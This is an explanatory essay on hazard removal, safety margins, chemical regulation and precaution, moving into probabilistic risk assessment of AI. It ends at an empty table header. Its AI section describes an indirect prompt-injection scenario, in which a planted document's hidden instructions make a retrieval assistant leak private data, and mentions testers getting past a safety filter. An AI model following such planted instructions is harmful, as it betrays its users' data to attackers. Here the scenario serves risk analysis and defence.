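Removing a hazard is often the hardest option for companies to adopt. It is easiest before anyone has chosen a process or built a plant, but that is also when people know least about how the process will behave. Kletz's example of a missed opportunity is Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation that was safer because it held less material. It could also halve the cost of the distillation equipment, but that equipment was a small part of a project's total cost, so the saving didn't persuade project managers to risk delays with an unfamiliar machine. Few companies had a central department willing to pay for a first trial.

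### Does the order work?

The best evidence comes from *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 studies covering 120 safety measures. Sixteen of the studies were randomised controlled trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 followed injuries or similar measures over time. Engineering controls prevented more injuries than other approaches did, particularly when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. Safety training was ineffective on its own.

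This supports changing the workplace before trying to change the workers. It does not support the order of all five levels, because Dyreborg and colleagues put elimination and substitution in the same category as machine guards, so their review can't show whether removing a hazard works better than guarding it. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the review covered accidents, not illnesses that develop over years of exposure.

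Other researchers doubt that anyone has tested the full order properly. A 2026 systematic review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, *What is a safety 'control'?*, found no agreed definition of a safety control and no validated way to judge whether one is adequate. It concluded that the hierarchy rests more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence. *Hierarchies of Hazard Control* objects that people sort measures into categories and then assume the categories run from most to least effective. It proposes only three priorities (eliminate the hazard, then use engineering, then use administrative methods), with a separate list of nine strategies for reducing risk.

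Measuring inherent safety is also difficult. The National Research Council found many scoring systems but no consensus on which to use. Most combine fire, explosion and toxicity into one score using weights chosen by the system's designer, so two engineers who agree on the facts could still rank the same two plants differently by using different systems.

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) argue in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* that the hierarchy may mislead hospitals. They classified 42 safety measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned. By the hierarchy's standards, 35 were weak administrative controls, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution, which replaced several types of pump for preventing blood clots with a standard one. But training, an administrative control, can mean a lecture or a realistic team simulation,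 and if staff don't know how to do a procedure, teaching them may work better than buying equipment.

Liberati and colleagues did not test whether the 42 measures worked, so their study does not show that the "weak" ones were effective. Their argument is still reasonable, because a hospital can't eliminate hazards such as surgery and powerful drugs that are also the treatment. The hierarchy is most useful as an order in which to look for options. Someone who starts at the top has to ask whether the hazard needs to be there, as the managers at Bhopal should have asked about their tanks.

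### Europe's dispute over chemicals

Regulators of consumer products have fewer options than factory managers because they can't install ventilation everywhere a product is used. They can restrict a chemical for its intrinsic properties, or wait for a risk assessment to show that people are likely to absorb a harmful amount.

Lofstedt studied this choice in a 2011 article based on 45 interviews with European Commission officials and with regulators, policymakers and industry representatives in eight EU countries. The article followed two chemicals, the plastics ingredient BPA and the flame retardant deca-BDE. Lofstedt found no clear agreement on when to use either approach, even between agencies in the same country. In Sweden, the chemicals agency wanted to ban BPA because of its hazards, while the food agency wanted a risk assessment.

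Lofstedt suspected that politics explained part of this, because politicians find it easy to ban things their own economies do not need. A British regulator told him that the Swedes were "hypocrites" for demanding blanket bans on unimportant substances while using risk assessment to protect their heavily contaminated fermented herring.

Scientists disagreed about BPA too. Concern began in the early 1990s, when American researchers found it moving from plastic laboratory bottles into water. Later studies reported harm to animals at low doses. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) objected that some of these studies were small, that other researchers could not reproduce their results, and that researchers had mostly injected BPA into animals' blood, although people swallow it. These are good reasons to doubt a study, but they do not show that BPA is safe.

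The evidence on deca-BDE remained inconclusive for years. The European Commission exempted it from an EU ban in 2005, and the European Parliament challenged the exemption in court and won. *Understanding the mismatch between the demands of risk assessment and practice* (Alcock, MacGillivray and Busby, 2011) describes a gap between the evidence regulators demanded and what scientists were producing, partly because the chemists studying deca-BDE had no standard methods. If a rule requires proof before action, delays like this favour products already on the market.

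The case for assessing risk first is that almost everything is hazardous in some way. In *The Risk Versus Hazard Debate*, Chakraborty (2012) reports on an Oxford panel in which Lofstedt warned that hazard-based rules, if applied consistently, could ban petrol, cars and computers. Dave Bench, chief scientist of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, argued that regulators can often leave a hazard in place and reduce people's exposure to it. Bench also worried about a 2011 EU pesticides law that requires a substance to pass hazard tests before it gets a risk assessment. If the law defined those tests badly, regulators might have to withdraw useful products and so increase some other risk. The panel's agreement is unsurprising, because it included no one from the environmental groups that favour hazard-based rules.

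Lofstedt's article appeared with replies, published online in 2017. One is *How Chemicals Are Regulated in the European Union* (Jørgensen, 2017), from the European Parliament's environment committee. Another, *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2017), calls it confusing to assume that there are two separate methods of assessment. A different comment with the same title sides with Lofstedt and blames the hazard-based approach for the fate of both chemicals. Between them, the critical replies argue that Lofstedt exaggerated the divide, that some of the bans he discussed rested on risk assessments, and that he neglected uncertainty.

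The critics were largely right about BPA. Lofstedt mentions in his own slides that a Danish institute had done a risk assessment, which the Commission asked EFSA to review after Denmark proposed its ban. The choice of products also shows that exposure mattered. Denmark acted only on materials in contact with food for children under three, and the Commission only on baby bottles. Commissioner Dalli's own explanation of the EU ban supported the critics on uncertainty.

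### The dispute in 2026

European campaigners now put their case in terms of the "generic risk approach", which the campaign group ChemSec explains in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (June 2026). If a widely used substance causes cancer, disrupts hormones or persists in the environment, regulators restrict it on the assumption that people will be exposed to it, without calculating how much. In a specific risk assessment, by contrast, regulators estimate exposure for each use and act only if it exceeds a safe level. Despite its name, the generic approach is close to what Lofstedt calls hazard-based, but it includes a standard assumption about exposure.

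The EU's Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability proposed using the generic approach for all the most harmful substances. ChemSec was still campaigning for this in 2026, and complained that authorities were still setting "safe" levels for chemicals that disrupt hormones. In 2010 it argued that the risks of chemicals were "simply impossible to contemplate", but it now accepts that a specific assessment might work in a sealed-off setting where all routes of exposure are known.

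ChemSec's case is strongest for PFAS, a large family of industrial chemicals that hardly break down, spread through waterways and build up in the food chain. Suppose a factory releases one tonne a year of a chemical, and half of the amount in the environment breaks down each year. That amount levels off at about 2 tonnes, and most of it is gone within a few years of the factory stopping. If the chemical never breaks down, 30 tonnes build up over 30 years and remain after the factory stops. An assessment could therefore be correct that today's exposure is acceptable and still lead to a bad decision.

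ChemSec also argues that many of the worst chemicals have no safe level. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a chemical with no safe level can still pose only a tiny risk at a tiny dose. But to show that the dose is tiny, regulators would need to know how people come into contact with the chemical at every stage from the factory to the rubbish dump, and ChemSec points out that they often do not even know where companies use it.

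### Banning too soon and waiting too long

A regulator can err by banning something harmless or by waiting for proof while harm accumulates. Asbestos and leaded petrol are the usual examples of waiting too long. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after it is inhaled, so most of the people harmed by a given year's use fall ill long after their exposure could have been prevented. Lead from petrol settled in roadside soil and has remained there since cars stopped using leaded fuel.

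BPA looks like a milder example. ChemSec recounts that EFSA kept its daily limit in 2010, cut it by a factor of 10 in 2015, and cut it by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023, when it concluded that people of all ages were at risk. Judged by the 2023 limit, the 2010 limit was about 200,000 times too high. The baby-bottle ban that Lofstedt criticised therefore looks better now than it did then. However, the lower limit doesn't measure how many people were harmed, and EFSA found the mistake through further risk assessment.

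ChemSec also claims that there is no example of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical. The claim comes from a campaign group, and even if true, it is weak evidence because needless bans are hard to notice. After a ban, researchers have less reason to keep studying the chemical, and nobody sees what would have happened without the ban. The harms turn up elsewhere, perhaps as higher prices or as house fires that a flame retardant would have slowed.

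The choice depends on the cost of each option and the chance of harm. In an invented example, a regulator suspects that a chemical is harmful, and research will settle the question in ten years. A substitute costs €10 million a year more, so banning the chemical now costs €100 million over the ten years. If the chemical is harmful, it does €200 million of damage a year, so waiting costs €2 billion if it is harmful and nothing if it is not. On average, the ban is cheaper if the chance of harm is above 5%.

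If the only substitute is poor and costs €150 million a year, the ban costs €1.5 billion over ten years and is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 75%. If the chemical also persists, so that the pollution from those ten years eventually does three times as much damage, the threshold falls to 25%. A real regulator would not know any of these figures well, but would often know whether a good substitute exists and whether the chemical breaks down.

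A needless ban is also easier to correct than a failure to ban a harmful substance. A government can lift the ban, although by then factories may have closed and skilled workers may have left, whereas PFAS are hard to remove from a river.

### When the replacement is also dangerous

A regrettable substitution replaces a known hazard with another that turns out to be as bad or worse. Refrigerators are a well-documented case. Early models used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. From around 1930, manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are far less toxic. Judged by the hazards known at the time, the switch was an excellent example of inherently safer design.

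In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were rising into the upper atmosphere and could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Their chemical stability made CFCs safe in a kitchen, but it also let them last long enough to reach the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit them.

The case shows that a comparison limited to known hazards favours the newer substance, because people have had less time to discover its hazards. A manufacturer can reduce this problem by checking whether the replacement persists or spreads, even when nobody has yet found any harm from it. The case does not show that manufacturers should have kept the poisonous gases.

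Sometimes removal only moves a hazard. The National Research Council gives the example of a plant that switches to a smaller storage tank and so must receive its chemicals by road instead of rail. A rail car holds roughly ten times as much as a truck, so 50 deliveries a year become about 500. This makes the plant's neighbours safer, but not necessarily the people who live along the road. A spill could happen anywhere along it, without the detectors that a plant has, and the local emergency crew may know little about the chemical. Whether the total risk falls depends on the route. The American plant that began making its own MIC avoided this problem by eliminating both the stock and the deliveries.

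### Conditions that favour removal

Removing a hazard makes the most sense when people can identify the source of the harm, such as the tank at Bhopal. Two of the hospital teams that Liberati and colleagues studied were trying to get staff to recognise and treat dangerous conditions such as sepsis sooner. Delays in doing so have many causes, including poor handovers, noise and unclear responsibilities, so the teams had no single source to remove.

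There should also be a substitute for the hazard, or a way to manage without it, and someone should have checked that alternative for hazards of its own. Many companies could do without large stocks of MIC at little cost. Almost nobody could have done without petrol in 2011, so Lofstedt's warning about banning it works as an argument against acting on hazard alone. It is a much weaker argument against removing lead from petrol, because cars could run without lead.

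The case for removing a hazard is stronger when the harm is persistent or irreversible, since people can't wait for the damage to appear and then undo it. It is also stronger when exposure is hard to control. Bench is right that a company can protect people from a hazard it does not fully understand by keeping them away from it, but the company must know how they might come into contact with it. A factory that uses a chemical in a closed system can know this fairly well, while the maker of a plastic cannot track it through millions of homes and into waste.

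These conditions sometimes conflict. Deca-BDE persists in the environment, and its makers cannot control where it goes once it is in people's homes, which favours removing it. But it is used to slow fires, so removing it without a replacement could lead to more deaths, and another flame retardant might be just as harmful. Kletz's question can resolve the conflict for some products. If a manufacturer can make a television casing from a material that does not burn, the casing doesn't need a flame retardant.

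## What protects against dangers that nobody has identified?

Designers can remove a hazard only after recognising it, but some protective measures work even against dangers that nobody has recognised. A lifeboat is useful whether a ship hits an iceberg, catches fire or fails in a way its builders never imagined. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorts them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, "safe fail" and procedural safeguards. The paper argues that these methods are easier to understand once people distinguish known probabilities from unknown ones.

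### Safety factors

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load its designer expects. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is calculated to carry twice the heaviest load expected. Builders have probably always added some extra strength, but Hansson dates the numerical version to the second half of the nineteenth century. The German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Some safety margins are fixed amounts rather than multiples, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

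Engineers use safety factors to cover five sources of failure:

- loads heavier than anyone foresaw
- materials worse than anyone foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- a way of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe the variation in loads and materials with probabilities, but those probabilities are least reliable for the extreme cases that cause accidents. Suppose tests on some steel parts show an average strength of 100 units and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the parts vary) of 15. Two common curves, the normal and the lognormal, fit these figures, and both imply that about a quarter of the parts are weaker than 90. But the normal curve implies that 1 part in 2,300 is weaker than 50, while the lognormal curve implies 1 in 400,000. An engineer would have to test a huge number of parts to find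 out which curve is right, and it is usually simpler to make all the parts stronger.

It may be impossible to assign a meaningful probability to a wrong theory, an unknown way of failing or a designer's mistake, but extra strength still gives some protection against them. If a designer overestimates a beam's strength by 50%, a beam with a safety factor of 2 can still carry a third more than the expected load.

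Building in extra strength costs money and requires some idea of the load. Doubling the strength of a sea wall does little good if the waves are ten times as powerful as the designer expected. A stronger bridge deck also doesn't help if the river washes away the foundations.

A safety factor can also rest on a false assumption. In July 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst in mid-air. *No Left Turns*, a NASA safety presentation (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2008), notes that the engine was still within its limit of 18,000 take-offs and landings, which included a safety factor of 3. The calculation assumed defect-free parts, but manufacturing had left microscopic flaws in the titanium. A factor of 4 would have set the limit at 13,500, and the airline would have retired the disk before it burst. But the airline would also have scrapped every sound disk after a quarter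 fewer flights, and at the time nobody had a clear reason to choose 4 over 3.

### Automatic shutdown

A steam boiler has a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. A train may have a "dead man's handle" that stops it if the driver falls asleep. Hansson calls this negative feedback. The valve responds to the pressure itself, so the designer does not have to foresee every reason the pressure might rise.

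The designer still has to choose the right thing to measure, and the machine needs a safe state to return to. A pressure valve doesn't help with a crack that opens at normal pressure. An airliner can't stop in the air the way a train can stop on the track. The reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed, but their fuel kept giving off heat, and the tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling it.

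### Barriers that fail together

Engineers also place several barriers in a row, so that if one fails, the next may still hold. Hansson's example is Sweden's plan for burying nuclear waste in copper canisters, each surrounded by a layer of clay and then by deep rock. The full series of barriers would be unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, but the clay and rock are there in case the copper fails for a reason nobody included in the calculation.

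Several barriers in a row can be extremely reliable, but only if they fail independently. The safeguards at Bhopal did not fail independently. If three barriers each fail 1 time in 100, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But if a single event, such as a flood, also defeats all three 1 time in 1,000, they fail together about a thousand times as often.

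| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers with a shared cause of failure | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four barriers with the same shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three barriers, one of them immune to the shared cause | About 1 in 91,000 |

A fourth barrier of the same kind would add almost no protection here, because the flood would disable it too. Moving one of the existing barriers to higher ground makes the system about 90 times safer.

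Flight 232 is a real case of this problem. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, used three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces and could still fly after losing any one of them. The director of a private safety institute said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying* that design engineers expected all three to fail about once every 300 years. But the pipes ran close together in the tail, where space was limited, according to *McDonnell Douglas D-10* by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Debris from the burst disk disabled all three systems, and 111 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. Four years earlier, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had lost all four of its hydraulic systems when a bulkhead ruptured in the tail, where the systems came together.

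Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, distinguish the root cause, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several components. Engineers find coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. For example, two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have plugged the pipe connection they share. This search is useful against unidentified dangers because an engineer can see that three pipes run through the same small space without knowing what might cut them.

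The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came to a similar conclusion about nuclear plants after Fukushima. According to SONE's summary, *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the agency found that layered defence is still valid, but the layers need to be independent and varied enough that one hazard cannot defeat them all. Making them so can be expensive, and sometimes there is little room for it, as in the tail of an aircraft.

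### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

The hull of the *Titanic* had sixteen compartments designed to be watertight, and the ship could float with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save. Hansson argues that a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong, which could be disastrous.

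One objection is that the same money could save far more lives elsewhere, for example in hospitals. Hansson raises this but does not say how much an engineer should pay to guard against a mistaken calculation. Without some limit, the argument for such protection would also justify a second set of lifeboats in case the first failed, then a third, and so on.

Ord and colleagues proposed a formula that accounts for the chance that an analysis is flawed, and it can help to set a limit. Suppose lifeboats cost $10 million over the ship's life and would save 1,000 people if it sank. If the chance of sinking is 1 in 100,000, the lifeboats cost $1 billion per expected life saved. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the ship has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking. The overall chance of sinking is then about 1 in 1,000, and the cost falls to about $10 million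 per expected life saved. If the chance of a bad analysis is only 1%, the cost is about $90 million.

Hansson is probably right about a ship of a radically new design, because experience has not yet tested the analysis. His argument is weaker for the hundredth ship of a type that has sailed safely for decades, and for safeguards that work against only one kind of accident, whereas lifeboats can help in almost any sinking.

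People who are sure that an accident cannot happen are unlikely to make this calculation. *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was 'Simply Unthinkable', Says IAEA Fukushima Report* (Dalton, 2015) describes the IAEA's finding that Japanese nuclear operators assumed their plants were too safe for an accident on the scale of Fukushima, and that regulators did not challenge them.

### Matching the strategy to the problem

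Governments face similar choices about whole technologies. In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, Klinke and Renn (2002) propose choosing a strategy according to what makes the problem difficult. If governments know the probability and the damage fairly well, they can use what Klinke and Renn call a risk-based strategy, managing risks one at a time and starting with the worst.

If people know too little to rank the risks, Klinke and Renn recommend a precaution-based strategy, such as limiting where and for how long the activity takes place. Without reliable probabilities, a regulator can still ask how widely any harm could spread, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. By these criteria, a chemical that persists in rivers deserves more caution than one that breaks down in a day, even if nobody has shown that either is harmful.

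Klinke and Renn's discourse-based strategy is for ambiguity, by which they mean disagreement about how serious or acceptable a harm is. More data cannot settle a dispute between people who agree on the facts but value them differently, so Klinke and Renn want the public to help evaluate the risk instead of hearing about it after experts have decided. These discussions may also reveal dangers that the experts missed, although that is not their main purpose.

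Using Klinke and Renn's scheme requires someone to decide which kind of problem a risk poses, and people often disagree about that too. Sweden's food and chemicals agencies, for example, disagreed over how to handle BPA. The scheme would not have settled this, but it would have made clear that the agencies first had to decide how far to trust the existing evidence.

### Precaution without prohibition

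The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. An Econlib article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky quotes the version that San Francisco made law in 2003. Under that law, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, the city may not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as sufficient reason to postpone protective measures.

Precaution can mean introducing a technology slowly, although critics often equate the precautionary principle with prohibition. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a matter of degree. For technologies that can credibly help against climate change, the OECD sees a choice between ordinary risk-based regulation and, where the potential harm justifies them, restrictions, strict monitoring and gradual introduction.

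A hypothetical new product injures 1 in 1,000 users within a year. If a regulator allows only 3,000 people to use it at first, it will injure three of them on average, and there is a 95% chance of at least one injury. If a million people had started using it at once, it would have injured about 1,000. Three cases might go unnoticed if the injury is a common illness, so the regulator also needs good monitoring.

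Gradual introduction works badly when harm takes decades to appear or results only from large-scale use. A trial of CFC refrigerators in a few thousand kitchens would have shown that they were safer than older refrigerators, but not that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

Precaution can also block benefits and leave other dangers in place. The OECD cites figures showing that 409 nuclear reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, but only 194 in the three decades after it. The slowdown may have had causes other than safety fears. But if those fears led countries to build fewer reactors and burn more fossil fuel instead, caution about nuclear accidents made climate change worse. The OECD asks whether using nuclear power might be the precautionary choice, given what people now know about climate change.

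The Econlib article objects more broadly that the principle assumes protective rules do not themselves harm health. This is a fair criticism of some bans, but San Francisco's wording does not require that assumption. It rules out one excuse for delay, and officials can still compare the harms of acting with the harms of waiting.

Nassim Taleb and colleagues, whom the OECD quotes, apply the precautionary principle only where ruin is possible and leave everything else to ordinary risk management. Their version avoids needless bans on products whose harms people could correct later. It doesn't settle cases in which people fear ruin from either choice, as some do when weighing nuclear power against climate change.

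### Trial, error and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to prevent every harm in advance was itself dangerous. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), he defended this view in a letter dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that people can't try anything new if they must first have a guarantee against error, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Early models of a technology are rarely reliable, and people make later ones safer by correcting the faults they find, so fewer trials leave more faults in place. Guarding against every imaginable harm also uses up resources that people may need to deal with a harm they didn't foresee.

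Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing harm, which, according to the Econlib article, requires knowing what the harm will be, how likely it is and which remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience means recovering from harm and learning from it. It depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations, which help in emergencies that nobody predicted.

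Wildavsky advised countries to use several sources of energy, so that they could cope if one proved dangerous or ran short. For the same reason, he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. He would also have used anticipation to guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and he accepted that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond.

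Aviation shows how well trial and error can work. After the crash of Flight 232, investigators issued 29 safety recommendations, and the FAA revised its guidance on protecting aircraft from engine debris. The industry could learn from the accident because it had thousands of other aircraft to improve.

But this method works only if people can survive the errors. If every trial of a technology has a 1 in 100 chance of causing irrecoverable disaster, the chance of getting through 100 trials without one is about 37%. Wildavsky suggested relying more on resilience the more we trust future generations to choose wisely, but this is of little help if an error leaves them no choices. People must also notice errors in time, which they did not do with asbestos. And those harmed by an error may have had no say in the trial. Wildavsky wrote that pioneers bear the burdens of premature development, but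 the people who lived around the Bhopal plant had not volunteered to take that risk.

### Security by design and preparedness

Security by design is one of the two additions to risk management that van den Berg recommends for computer systems. It means making products secure from the start and keeping them secure for as long as people use them. Saltzer and Schroeder published eight principles for this in 1975. One is to keep designs simple, because every extra feature may add a weakness. Another, least privilege, is to give each user or program only the access it needs. An attacker who takes over an account with little access can do only limited damage, however they got in.

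Like inherently safer design, these principles remove weaknesses instead of guarding them. The main difficulty is commercial, because security testing is slow and expensive and companies compete to release products quickly. Van den Berg replies that security can attract customers, that liability laws would make companies pay for faulty products, and that AI tools can help find faults before release. But attackers can use such tools too, and van den Berg accepts that near-complete security is almost impossible.

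Van den Berg's other recommendation is preparedness, on the assumption that some incidents will happen anyway. For example, staff might ask whether the entry gates at their headquarters would open during an internet outage, and whether the crisis team could reach one another if the phones stopped working. The organisation could then install manual controls on the gates, buy satellite phones and hold exercises.

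A real emergency will rarely match the one people practised for. Van den Berg argues that much of the preparation is useful anyway, because gates that open by hand, for example, also help in a fire or a terrorist attack. This is a good reason to spend money on equipment and skills that suit many emergencies before writing a detailed plan for one.

The crew of Flight 232 had no plan for losing all three hydraulic systems, because their manual covered the loss of only one or two. They had training in teamwork, which United had introduced after another airline's crash in 1972, and the captain brought an off-duty instructor forward from the cabin to help. By varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, they steered the aircraft to an airport, and 185 people survived. Investigators praised the training, but their simulator tests showed that no crew could have learned to land the aircraft safely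 without hydraulics.

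## How far can the risks of AI be listed, estimated and treated one by one?

Teamwork training helped the crew of Flight 232, but general preparation does not show an organisation which danger to deal with first. Managers set those priorities through risk-by-risk management, in which they estimate each danger and compare the estimates. Ziosi and colleagues divide the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation (called "treatment" in many standards).

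### One risk from start to finish

Ziosi and colleagues give the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals who target small businesses could use AI to collect email addresses, write the software and compose messages that trick staff into opening it. The figures below are invented.

A company about to release a chatbot model first sets the scope. It will count only small businesses' losses over one year that exceed what criminals would have caused without the model. Before anyone estimates these extra losses, the company also decides to accept up to $20 million of them.

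The period over which a risk is assessed can change how serious it looks. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm that is improbable in one interaction with an AI system can be probable over a year of interactions. If one conversation in 10 million contributes to an attack, a billion conversations a year will contribute to about 100 attacks.

Next, the company's staff identify the hazard, which is the model's ability to write malicious software and persuasive messages. They list the events that could follow, the losses these would cause and the existing safeguards. Then they estimate the losses with and without the model.

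| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 300 |
| Attacks that succeed | 5% | 8% |
| Loss per successful attack | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total yearly loss | $50 million | $120 million |

The extra losses come to $70 million a year, well over the limit. The company therefore trains the model to refuse requests for malicious software and closes the accounts of people who keep asking. If these measures prevent three-quarters of the extra losses, $17.5 million remains. This residual risk is under the limit, so the company releases the model and watches for signs that its estimates were wrong.

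These estimates could easily be wrong. If the model raised the success rate to 12% instead of 8%, the residual risk would be $32.5 million, and the company should not have released it. At 6%, the residual risk would be $10 million. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests giving a range, such as 25% to 50%, instead of a single figure like 40%, and describing separately how strong the knowledge behind it is. Somebody still has to decide which end of the range to use, and here that choice alone determines whether the company releases the model. Using the upper end deliberately overestimates the risk to be cautious, while using the lower end avoids unnecessary restrictions.

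*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a fuller version of this calculation. Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into steps and estimate the losses without AI. They then use a model's test scores to judge how much that model would change each estimate, and combine the results statistically. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Suitable experts were scarce, so language models simulated them for the other eight. Simulating experts costs little, but researchers still need to test the simulated experts on questions with known answers.

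The same paper warns that a few enormous attacks may account for much of the damage. In the ransomware example, if one successful attack in 1,000 caused an extra $100 million of damage, the average loss per attack would double. Experts who think about a typical attack could easily overlook such rare losses.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a chain of events is to end in disaster. They often start with the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but a language model has no such parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their method starts with what a system can do and uses wide bands instead of exact probabilities.

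Assessors review the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly get and nothing else changed. They look for harm the system could cause through competence, such as by planning a cyberattack well, and through incompetence, such as by giving the operators of a nuclear plant bad predictions.

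A more thorough assessment also covers pairs of items. For example, a model with extensive knowledge of computer security is more dangerous if it also has access to a company's network. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A list of 50 items has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest collecting known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination.

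The assessors then write out how each hazard could lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant looks up answers in a store of documents and can add outside documents to it. An attacker uses this ability to slip in a document that contains hidden instructions. When the assistant later retrieves the document to answer an ordinary question, it follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can work forward from the assistant's ability to add documents, or backward from the leak to everything that could have caused it.

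Each step gets a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. A simple version is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 20%, 10% and 5%, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000. If the true values are all three times as high, it is 1 in 37. Test results can improve some of these estimates. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, assessors could use that as partial evidence of how often an attacker would succeed, taking into account how realistic the tests were.

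Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Assessors can also use financial, environmental and other damage. A table converts likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The bands discourage false precision, but they hide large differences. A 1 in 5 chance of 700 deaths and a 1 in 50,000 chance of 500 million deaths both get a risk level of 7, although the expected deaths are 140 and 10,000. The likelihood scale also has no band for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. This hardly matters in practice, since nobody could justify such a small figure for an AI accident.

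The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group, so averaging does not hide a serious scenario. However, a system with fifty scenarios at level 5 gets the same headline result as a system with one, so readers also need the separate table that counts the scenarios at each level.

When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, its workbook was still in early user testing. Expert reviewers liked how it broke down complicated scenarios, but the paper reports no test of whether two teams would give the same system the same score.

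### Joining scenarios to estimates

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that most AI researchers do only half of this work. Some describe how a harm could happen without estimating its likelihood, which does not help a decision-maker weigh the harm against costs and benefits. Others measure what a model can do without working out how that would lead to harm. A high score on a hacking test might justify raising the estimated success rate in the ransomware example from 5% to 8%, but it would not show how many criminal groups there are or how much each victim loses.

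A detailed scenario also helps analysts notice connections between events, which published estimates tend to overlook, according to Touzet and colleagues. Suppose an attack succeeds only if an employee opens a message and the firm's antivirus software misses the malicious program, and each happens 20% of the time. If they are independent, 4% of attacks succeed. But a careless firm may be more prone to both failures. If each failure happens 35% of the time at half the firms and 5% of the time at the other half, each still happens 20% of the time on average, but 6.25% of attacks succeed.

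The paper also compares five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All of them combine probability estimates with firm requirements that rule out certain unacceptable events. AI developers cannot yet give strong guarantees against such events because they do not fully understand how their models work. They therefore have to rely more on estimates, with less data to support them.

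Breaking a risk into steps does not always produce a better estimate. In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader named Fabien argued that asking experts directly about total damage might be more informative. If attacks became very profitable, criminals might launch far more of them, and if firms were losing a lot of money, they would improve their defences. Multiplying a few fixed numbers leaves out both effects. An expert who estimates the total may have considered them, but other people cannot tell. Analysts could ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate when they differ widely.

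### What recent estimates look like

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the broadest sets of estimates. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers.

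The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | 95% interval | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
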